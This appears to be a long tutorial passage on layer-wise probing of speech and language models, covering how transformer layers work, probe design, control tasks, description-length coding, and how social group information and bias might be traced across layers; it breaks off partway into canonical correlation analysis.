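# Layer-wise analysis of speech and language models: where linguistic and social information appears, and how bias might be traced

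## What is a layer, and what does it mean for a property to emerge at one?

Layer-wise analysis is the study of what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation. Most current language models and speech recognisers are transformers, networks that turn their input into a sequence of vectors and pass these through a stack of similar processing blocks. Each block is a layer, and the vector it produces for one piece of the input is a hidden state. Researchers record the hidden states at each layer and try to recover properties of the input from them, such as a word's part of speech or the speaker's accent. If a model treats some speakers or social groups worse than others, the hidden states might also show at which layer the difference begins.

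Findings in this field often take the form "gender emerges at layer 8". What such a finding means depends on what a layer does and what "emerges" means. The French sentence *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books") can illustrate both. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) use it in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* because the plural *livres* is spelled differently from the singular *livre* but sounds the same. A listener learns the number from the article, *le* or *les*. The property to follow through the layers is the noun's grammatical number.

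### From a sentence to layer 0

A text model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, the example sentence has five. The model looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, number the layers from 0 to *L*; here layer 0 is the input to the first block and layer *L* is the output of the last. At layer 0, the vector for *livres* is the same in every sentence, except that it may also encode the token's position. Since *livre* and *livres* are different tokens, grammatical number is already available at this layer. Information that depends on neighbouring words is missing, such as the fact that *livres* is the object of the verb meaning "lose".

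The spoken sentence arrives as 16,000 measurements of sound pressure per second, too many to treat as tokens. A speech model therefore begins with a convolutional front end, a few layers of filters that slide along the signal and shorten it. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a speech encoder that learns from audio without transcripts and uses seven such layers. One keeps every fifth result and six keep every second, so the front end produces one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 measurements, or 20 milliseconds. Each vector, called a frame, covers 25 milliseconds of sound. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a recogniser that also produces one vector every 20 milliseconds. Whisper starts from a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 80 frequency bands at 10-millisecond intervals, and the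 second of its two convolutions halves the rate.

In the recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues analysed, an average word fills 19 frames. The spoken *livres* is thus a stretch of some 19 vectors, and none of them covers the sound that settles its number, which lies in *les*. (The front end of wav2vec 2.0 is a little less local than this suggests. To mark positions, the model adds to each frame a learned mixture of the frames around it, with a filter 128 frames wide, so even layer 0 can hold a trace of the article. The toy model further down leaves this out.)

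### What a block adds

A block leaves the incoming vector in place and adds to it. For position *t* and layer ℓ, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \Delta_t^{\text{att}} + \Delta_t^{\text{ff}},$$

where the two additions come from an attention step and a feed-forward step. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the embedding and everything that the blocks have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it.

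Attention computes three vectors from the hidden state at each position, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The match between the query at *t* and the key at *i* fixes how much of the value at *i* goes into the update at *t*:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \Delta_t^{\text{att}} = W_O \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i .$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and *W_O* is a learned matrix. Real blocks run several such "heads" side by side and add up their results. The feed-forward step, which is a small network, and the normalisation that rescales the vectors before each step both work on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation in a standard block that carries information from one position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory on this fact. If the frames of spoken *livres*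 contain the plural, attention has usually carried it there from the frames of *les*.

In an encoder, each position can draw on every other through attention, whereas in a decoder it can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A decoder's hidden state at position *t* therefore depends only on the first *t* tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. At *les*, a decoder's hidden states contain nothing about the noun to come except what *les* itself makes likely. Among text models, BERT is an encoder and the GPT models are decoders; wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are speech encoders. Whisper has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript token by token, drawing on the encoder's final output through an extra attention step. The decoder can therefore predict the *s* of *livres* from either the sound of *les* or the written *les* it has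 just produced. Whisper may thus represent grammatical number even if a researcher finds no trace of it in the encoder.

Combined models take in both speech and text. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one, SLAM, which runs speech and text through separate encoders and combines the outputs in a shared encoder. Many later systems feed the output of a speech encoder into a decoder-only language model as if it were a sequence of tokens.

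What the blocks add depends on pretraining, the first round of training on large general data. Text decoders learn by next-token prediction, so their last hidden state has to give a high probability to the token that actually follows. In masked prediction, the model predicts masked parts of the input from the context on both sides. BERT does this with words, while HuBERT and WavLM do it with audio, predicting cluster labels computed beforehand. In contrastive prediction, used by wav2vec 2.0, about half of the frames are masked, and for each one the model has to pick the true vector (in a simplified, discrete form) from among 100 distractors. Whisper learns by supervised recognition on transcribed audio, whereas wav2vec 2.0 becomes a recogniser only after fine-tuning on transcribed speech.

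These choices also affect how much social information the vectors carry. In wav2vec 2.0, the distractors come from the same recording as the right answer, so the speaker's voice doesn't help the model tell them apart. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this pushes the vectors towards leaving out information about the speaker. An objective that required the model to reconstruct the full sound would push them towards keeping it.

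### Why a property becomes easier or harder to read

An encoder receives no new input after layer 0, but properties become easier to recover in deeper layers, partly because attention adds context to each frame. In *les livres*, for example, the vowel of *les* marks the plural, so the noun's own frames lack this information until attention brings it over. The layer at which number first appears therefore depends on which frames are analysed. Many analyses average all the frames of a recording into one vector, which includes the vowel of *les* even at layer 0.

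A layer otherwise rearranges information already in the hidden state, which can make a property easier to read. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state at *livres* is 0 for a singular noun, and +1 or −1 for a plural, with the sign depending on whether the speaker's voice is high or low. This coordinate fully determines whether the noun is singular or plural, but a linear probe (a simple classifier that researchers train on the hidden states) can only set a threshold along it. If half the nouns are plural and half the voices are high, the best threshold correctly classifies every singular and half of the plurals, or 75% of the nouns. A feed-forward step can then write the coordinate's absolute value into an unused coordinate, where a threshold at 0.5 classifies every noun correctly.

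Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the general point. Fix a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, for example all linear ones, and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The first quantity is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in 𝒱 can reach when predicting the property *Y* from the vector *X*. The second is how much *X* lowers that penalty compared with predicting *Y* without it. When 𝒱 contains every possible function, the second quantity is Shannon's mutual information, which processing *X* cannot raise. When 𝒱 is restricted, processing can raise it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is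 useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to language models. If each sentence is assigned a unique whole number, that number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vector for the sentence, but the two are not equally useful.

A property can also become harder to read while it is still there. Later blocks add to the sum and normalisation rescales the total, so a component of fixed size shrinks relative to the rest. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes early features as still present in the sum but no longer individually addressable. The information may also have moved to other positions, where a probe on the noun's frames will miss it. A block can also delete information by adding the negative of what an earlier block wrote. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some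 components do this to free up room.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in text decoders, two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, after random initialisation and any finite number of ordinary training steps. The states for *le livre* and *les livres* therefore almost surely remain distinct, however poorly a probe does in the late layers. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and smooth components, and it does not extend to models whose numbers have been coarsely rounded, or to speech encoders, whose input is continuous. It also guarantees only that the states differ, however slightly, as with the sentence code in Hewitt's example. Still, for the models it covers, a probe's failure at layer 30 does not show that the model has erased the property by that layer.

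### Four claims in one phrase

This example follows grammatical number at the frames of *livres* through a speech encoder that has twelve blocks and outputs letters directly. The layout is invented, in the spirit of *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which treats a transformer as a program whose steps each fill in some coordinates for later steps to use.

| Layer | What the block has just done | Can a linear probe read the number? | Does changing the number coordinates here alter the transcript? |
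|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Nothing that involves *les* | No | No |
| 5 | Copied the number from *les*, in the ±1 form | Partly | Yes |
| 6 | Rewrote it as a single 0-or-1 coordinate | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Used that coordinate to choose the ending *-s* | Yes | No |
| 8 | Enlarged the coordinate, so that noise matters less | Best of all | No |
| 9–12 | Added other material | Yes | No |

"Number emerges at layer 8" could mean that grammatical number is readable there, which is true but equally true of layer 6. It could mean that number is most readable there, which is also true, and is what researchers report when they pick the best layer from a curve. It could mean that the model computes number there, which is false because the information arrived at layer 5 and took its linear form at layer 6. Or it could mean that the model uses number from layer 8 on, which is also false because the only block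 that depends on it has already run. Setting the coordinate to "singular" at layer 6 changes the transcript to *livre*, but setting it at layer 8 has no effect.

Several papers distinguish between reading information from a model and the model using it, though their terms differ. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, separate what information is present from what information is used. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) distinguishes "readout accessibility" from "intervention leverage", where an intervention is a deliberate change to hidden states like the one just described. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation as the toy model for why a late intervention may do little, which is that the relevant information may already have moved elsewhere. Apollo Research's *activation space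 interpretability may be doomed* raises a broader doubt. It argues that studying hidden states in isolation tends to find patterns that describe the states well but that the model's computations never use. If so, even a very clean readability curve doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

### Three things called bias

Like "emerge", "bias" has several meanings. It can mean that hidden states contain information about a social group, that error rates differ between groups of speakers (a group gap), or that the model tends to link a group with particular traits or roles (a stereotyped association). Any one of these can occur without the other two.

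The word *elle* indicates that a woman lost the books, and the voice may indicate that an elderly man is speaking. A probe might recover both pieces of information from a recogniser that transcribes men and women, young and old, equally well and associates no trait with any of them. Some systems, such as those for speaker identification, have to keep the information that distinguishes one voice from another.

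A recogniser can perform worse for one group even when nothing in the recordings identifies the group, though an example has to be contrived. Imagine two regions whose speech differs only in that the vowels of *le* and *les* are swapped. Speakers from both regions read equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, so the recordings from each region contain the same sounds in the same proportions, and no probe could tell from a recording where its speaker comes from. A recogniser trained only on the first region will still write *Elle a perdu le livre* when a speaker from the second says *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"). Two of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate is 40%, compared with zero for the first region. The recogniser has learned no association about either region. Real accents differ in more than one way, so in practice a performance gap and readable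 group information will often occur together, but this example shows that finding one does not prove the other.

Changing the subject of the written sentence can isolate a stereotype. *L'architecte a perdu les livres* doesn't indicate the architect's gender, because the elided article hides it and the noun has a single form. If half of the architects in a test set are women, the hidden states cannot encode which ones. A language model may still predict that the next sentence will begin with *il*, and with *elle* when the subject is *l'interprète*. The model has then associated each job with a gender, although the text contains no information about gender and there is no speech to mishear.

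## How does a trained probe read a property from a layer?

In the toy example, one column of the table listed the layers at which a linear probe can read the number of *livres*. For a real model, researchers have to find such layers by experiment. They train one probe per layer on labelled sentences or recordings. If the probe for layer 6 predicts the labels of new examples clearly better than a baseline does, the property is readable at layer 6. Choosing the probe and the baseline is the hard part, because the probe itself learns from the training examples and can score well for reasons that have little to do with the layer.

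### From hidden states to a score

Researchers first freeze the model so that training changes only the probe. Otherwise, the model could rearrange its hidden states to suit the probing task (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*).

The probe then needs a single vector for each labelled item. When a word consists of several tokens, Hewitt and colleagues average the token vectors, and for a property of the whole sentence, such as sentiment, they also average over the words. Speech requires more averaging because even a short command spans a hundred frames or more. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) compares five choices of frames for predicting a speaker's group from a voice command: the first frame, the first 50 frames (one second), the last frame, the last 50, or the whole recording.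 Averaging over the whole recording worked best, and single frames did much worse than 50. For every category except gender, the first second was far more informative than the last. The recordings all open with a wake phrase, which may give the probe a stable basis for comparing speakers, so the result might not carry over to free conversation.

The standard probe is linear. For the hidden state $h^\ell$ of layer ℓ, it computes

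$$p(y \mid h^\ell) = \text{softmax}(W^\ell h^\ell + b^\ell),$$

where *W* has one row of weights per label and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, such as singular and plural, this amounts to a weighted sum of the coordinates and a threshold. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Every layer gets its own *W* and *b*, so a model with 24 blocks needs 25 probes, counting layer 0. A more powerful alternative is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that passes $h^\ell$ through one or more non-linear steps first. An MLP can compute an absolute value, for instance, and so it could read the number of *livres* even in the ±1 form that defeated the linear probe.

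A probe is judged by its accuracy on data it has not seen, but that accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, an older text model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers, which read the sentence word by word. A probe for parts of speech reached 97.8% on layer 1 and 91.3% on layer 0, where no context is available. When they replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones, the layer 1 probe still reached 95.7%, because even a random layer mixes neighbouring words into each vector. Training those weights had therefore added about two points.

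The random baseline is best computed separately for each layer. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) did this for the gender of people described in short biographies. It found layers near the top of several encoders where gender was harder to extract than from the same layer of a random model.

### Two summaries of many layers

Curves with one score per layer are awkward to compare across properties, so Tenney and colleagues condense each curve into a single number, in two ways. They use edge probing, which gives the probe one or two marked stretches of a sentence, for example *perdu* and *livres*, and trains it to predict a label such as "direct object". The probe receives only the vectors inside these stretches, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the encoder.

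To find out which layers the probe relies on, Tenney and colleagues feed it a mixture of all of them:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{\ell} h_i^{\ell}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a).$$

The numbers *a* and the scale γ are learned together with the probe, and the weights *s* are positive and add up to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{\ell}.$$

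Suppose a small model has layers 0 to 3 and the probe learns the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The centre of gravity is then 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8.

The other summary, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. The probe for layer ℓ may mix layers 0 to ℓ but nothing above them. If *S*(ℓ) is its score on the evaluation data, then

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,[S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} [S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}.$$

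The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by the score each layer adds. If the four scores are 60, 75, 85 and 87, layers 1, 2 and 3 add 15, 10 and 2 points, and the expected layer is (1 × 15 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 2)/27 = 41/27, or about 1.5.

The centre of gravity and the expected layer differ because they measure different things. The centre of gravity uses the mixing weights, which are learned from the training data and show which layers are most useful to a probe that can read all of them. Layer 2 may get half the weight because it holds the property in its cleanest form. The expected layer reflects where the probe first solves the examples that need context, and it solved most of those at layer 1. The expected layer also leaves out the 60 points available at layer 0, whereas any weight on layer 0 lowers the centre of gravity. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the largest gains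 for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this gap to easy cases, which a probe can guess from shallow cues in early layers.

The expected layer can also mislead when a gain is negative. An extra layer can interfere with the probe and lower its score, as Tenney and colleagues saw in the last one or two layers of BERT. The formula then no longer gives an average. For example, scores of 60, 70, 70 and 65 would give an expected layer of −1. It is safer to look at the gains themselves before trusting the expected layer.

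### Reading a whole tree

Parts of speech label single words, but grammar also links words to each other. A dependency tree connects each word to the one it depends on. In *Elle a perdu les livres*, *elle*, *a* and *livres* attach to *perdu*, and *les* attaches to *livres*. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so *les* is one link from *livres*, two from *perdu* and three from *elle*.

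Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, test whether hidden states reproduce all these distances at once. Their structural probe learns a matrix *B* and measures the squared distance between two words after applying it:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j) \rVert^2 .$$

Training chooses *B* to minimise the gap between these values and the distances $d_T$ in hand-parsed sentences,

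$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \right| ,$$

where |*s*| is the length of the sentence.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice, and the French sentence shows why they might. *Elle*, *a* and *livres* are each one link from *perdu* and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, every pair of them would have to lie on opposite sides of *perdu*, which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, the lines from *perdu* to the three words only need to be at right angles to one another, since 1² + 1² = 2. Any tree can be laid out exactly this way if each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others.

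To turn the distances back into a tree, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that this tree contains. If the tree wrongly linked *elle* to *a* but got the other links right, the score would be three out of four, or 75%. Linking each word to the next would give two out of four.

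That crude strategy does about as well on real text, scoring 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed newspaper English. The structural probe scored 26.8% on ELMo's layer 0, 59.8% on a layer with random weights above it, 77.0% on ELMo's trained layer 1 and 82.5% on layer 15 of BERT-large. A matrix *B* with 64 or 128 rows did as well as a larger one, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 coordinates. A companion probe is trained so that the squared length of *Bh* matches a word's depth below the root of the tree, which gives the direction of the links.

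Scores like these average over many easy links between neighbouring words. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives a harder case, *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*, where *store* stands next to *was* but is four links away from it, while *chef* is one link away. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the probe systematically on such cases, using BERT-large and two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The probe tended to link words merely because they stood close together. Its accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when a subject and verb were only three words apart, and on very deeply nested links it did no better than raw distances between hidden states. Overall, it still clearly beat the baselines. A UUAS of 80% is therefore good evidence that the hidden states contain some syntax, but weaker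 evidence that a layer holds the entire tree.

The attachment score can also replace *S*(ℓ) in the calculation of the expected layer. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate the layer at which separate parts of the tree appear. Its probe for each layer can draw on all earlier layers, so the score doesn't fall in the late layers the way it does when researchers probe each layer alone. The two kinds of curve therefore aren't directly comparable.

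### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe could get most parts of speech right by identifying each word from its vector and memorising the word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can do this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and use it wherever the word occurs in the corpus, so *livres* might always be tagged as a preposition and *perdu* as a pronoun. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

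On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its selectivity was lower because it was much better at memorising the random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

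Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 of ELMo has higher accuracy than layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but layer 2 has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify at layer 1, so a probe there can rely more on memorized word-tag pairs. If so, layer 1's slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence of where the model represents parts of speech.

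The recipe can be adapted to other shortcuts. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original version to parts of speech, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to control for position. The second paper's probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

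Comparisons between models need a different control, because a model with better hidden states may do well on any probe. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained a control probe to recover distances between ready-made word vectors, a task that involves no syntax. Across 32 models, the scores of three syntax probes did not predict the models' overall accuracy at choosing grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. On one set of minimal pairs about irregular word forms, even the control probe's score correlated strongly with the models' accuracy.

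*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states cannot help a probe predict random labels. Its method, which probes a model through a prompt instead of an added classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The control score was probably high because hidden states that make words easy to identify also make the control task easier, even with random labels. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the layer as much as the probe.

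### Counting the effort

Accuracy ignores how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov measure the effort by treating the probe as a tool for compression. Imagine that a sender knows the labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. The receiver has no trained probe at the start, so the sender transmits a first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With *K* possible labels and the items divided into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total length of this "online code" is

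$$L = |B_1|\,\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{m=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_m}\log_2 q_{m-1}(y_j\mid x_j),$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of items in the first block, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the hidden state and the label of item *j*, and $q_{m-1}$ is the probe trained on all blocks before block *m*.

Suppose the labels for 1,000 nouns, each singular or plural, are sent in a block of 100 and then a block of 900. The first block takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 examples from one layer gives every remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the second block takes 137 bits, for 237 in total. If a probe on another layer gives them only 0.6, the second block takes 663 bits, for 763 in total. Both layers might support the same accuracy once the probe has seen all 1,000 nouns, but the shorter code shows that grammatical number is much easier to learn from the first layer.

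An alternative, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges for their complexity:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the first term grows as the two move apart. The codes gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo. The table shows the length of the online code, in thousands of bits, next to the accuracy of an ordinary MLP probe.

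| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needed a much longer code for the random tags. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. By accuracy, the MLP probe ranked layer 1 above layer 2 with one random seed and below it with another, while code length clearly separated the layers. Code length grows with the number of labels, so comparisons are fair only on the same data, or after dividing the length of a uniform code, which uses the same number of bits for every label, by the probe's code length.

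### Separating context from the word itself

Subtracting the layer-0 score from a later layer's score can give a misleading measure of what context adds when the two layers encode different information. For example, *livre* is usually a noun, but in *il livre* ("he delivers") it is a verb. Suppose a probe on layer 0 tags 90% of words correctly by always choosing each word's usual tag. Layer 10 has lost some of the information about usual tags but encodes the exceptions, and a probe on it gets 70%. The difference is −20 points, even though layer 10 contains information from context that layer 0 lacks.

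Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing, which gives the probe both vectors side by side:

$$\text{Perf}([h^0; h^{\ell}])-\text{Perf}([h^0; \mathbf{0}]),$$

where Perf is the probe's performance and the zeros stand in for the missing layer. If the probe with both vectors reaches 97%, layer 10 gets credit for 7 points. With the log-probability of the correct label as the measure of performance, the difference estimates how much usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, the layer adds to layer 0.

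Measured by simple subtraction, part-of-speech information in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 2. Under conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a twelve-block relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information that layer 0 lacks also persisted into much deeper layers than the ordinary curve suggested. Conditioning made no difference for names and sentiment. The method could also be useful for speech. For example, using pitch as the baseline would show whether a layer contains information about a speaker's gender that pitch doesn't provide.

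### When the probe learns the speakers

A probe on speech can memorise voices, just as a probe on text can memorise words. Suppose a researcher wants to predict dialect from recordings of 500 people, each saying 100 commands. The data set has 50,000 recordings but only 500 speakers to learn from. If each person's recordings cluster tightly, the probe can learn which label goes with each cluster. A linear probe is powerful enough to do this. Hidden states in large speech encoders have 1,024 dimensions, and in a space of that size a flat boundary can split up to 1,025 points into two groups in every possible way, unless the points are specially aligned. The probe could therefore fit two dialect labels to the 500 voices even if the labels were random.

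If the researcher divides the recordings at random, the same voices appear in the training and test data, and a probe that has memorised speakers' labels gets an excellent test score. Dividing by speaker keeps each voice in only one set, but it requires speaker identifiers, which some corpora lack. Meta's Fair-Speech data has none, so Herron and colleagues treated everyone with the same combination of recorded attributes as one person. This prevented the overlap but left 146 groups instead of the 593 speakers reported for the corpus. It also made the test harder, because the probe never trained on the exact combinations in the test data.

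Dividing by speaker reveals memorisation without preventing it. Herron and colleagues first used ordinary linear probes on wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM and found huge differences between training and test performance. They then split the probe into two linear steps. A projection $M_P$ reduces the hidden state to five numbers, and a classifier $M_C$ predicts the group from those. A third component, $M_{\text{SID}}$, tries to identify the speaker from the same five numbers. It is trained in the usual way, but its gradient, the signal that shows how to reduce its errors, reaches the projection with the sign reversed. In the general form of this technique, the projection's update is

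$$M_P \leftarrow M_P - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}}{\partial M_P} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}}{\partial M_P}\right),$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a prediction error, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reversal. The projection thus changes so as to make the group easier to predict and the speaker harder. Herron and colleagues first train all three parts without the reversal until they settle, then switch it on and train until they settle again.

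The narrow projection alone does not stop the probe from memorising voices, because for a label with two values, two linear steps through five numbers can express exactly the same classifiers as a single linear step. It does limit how much information about the speaker can pass through, which makes that information easier for the reversed gradient to remove. Widths of 10 and 50 gave similar results, which also suggests that the reversal matters more than the exact width.

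Removing information about who is speaking conflicts with keeping information about the speaker's group, because the group is itself a fact about the speaker. Five numbers that reveal gender also narrow down who is talking, so a strong reversal may remove some of the group information the researcher was looking for. A low score from such a probe is therefore weaker evidence that the information is absent than a high score is that it is present.

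### Simple or powerful probes?

All these safeguards treat a powerful probe with some suspicion. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a mistake. If probing is meant to find out how much information the hidden states *R* hold about a property *T*, the quantity of interest is the mutual information *I*(*T*;*R*), and any probe *q* gives a lower bound on it:

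$$I(T;R) \;\geq\; H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average penalty. The gap between the two sides shrinks as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones, so the best available probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task is a false choice. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

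Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction using information theory. They also compare control tasks with the control functions proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which remove the context from a hidden state and measure how much information is lost. The two criteria make the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and they largely agree in practice.

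Pimentel and colleagues show that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps all inputs distinct, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that layers in text decoders do this at the last token. A perfect probe would get the same score at every such layer, so its scores would reveal something about language but not how the layers differ. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information.

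Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT's hidden states yielded more part-of-speech information than fastText, a set of word vectors without context, in only five of eleven languages. In the other six they yielded less, which the theory rules out and which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to limited training data. Even with their most powerful probes, the estimates depended on the classifier and the amount of data used to train it.

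Comparing layers therefore requires a restricted probe, but it need not be linear. For parts of speech, the linear probe and the MLP were almost equally accurate, and Herron and colleagues found no significant gain from a two-layer MLP in detecting speaker groups. But when the task was to find the word on which another depends, the simple probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiments scored 89.0% and an MLP scored 93.9%. This suggests that simple probes miss some of the syntax in ELMo, although the MLP was also less selective.

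Running both a linear probe and an MLP probe can be more informative than running only one. In the toy model, a linear probe would score 75% at layer 5, where number is still in the ±1 form, and 100% at layer 6, while an MLP could reach 100% at both. The MLP's accuracy would show where the information first appears, and the layer where the gap between the two curves closes would show where the model changed the information's form.

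## What can be measured without training a probe for the property?

Several methods can analyze a layer without training a probe for the property. They compare the layer with a second set of vectors, or describe how its hidden states are positioned relative to one another. Most of them are influenced more by coordinates that vary a lot, whereas a linear probe can detect a property even in coordinates that vary very little, because training can give those coordinates large weights.

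Suppose, for example, that a layer represents each spoken noun with two coordinates. The first is +10 for a high voice and −10 for a low one, and the second is +1 for a plural and −1 for a singular. All four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can recover grammatical number perfectly from the second coordinate, but some of the measures below are barely affected by it.

### Canonical correlation

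Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two vectors for each item, *x* from a layer and *y* from somewhere else. It finds one weighted sum of the coordinates of *x* and one of *y* that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$v_1, w_1 = \arg\max_{v,w}\ \text{corr}(v^\top x,\; w^\top y).$$

It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same vector. This continues until the shorter vector has no directions left, which gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. The usual summary is their mean, though *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also lists the mean of their squares.

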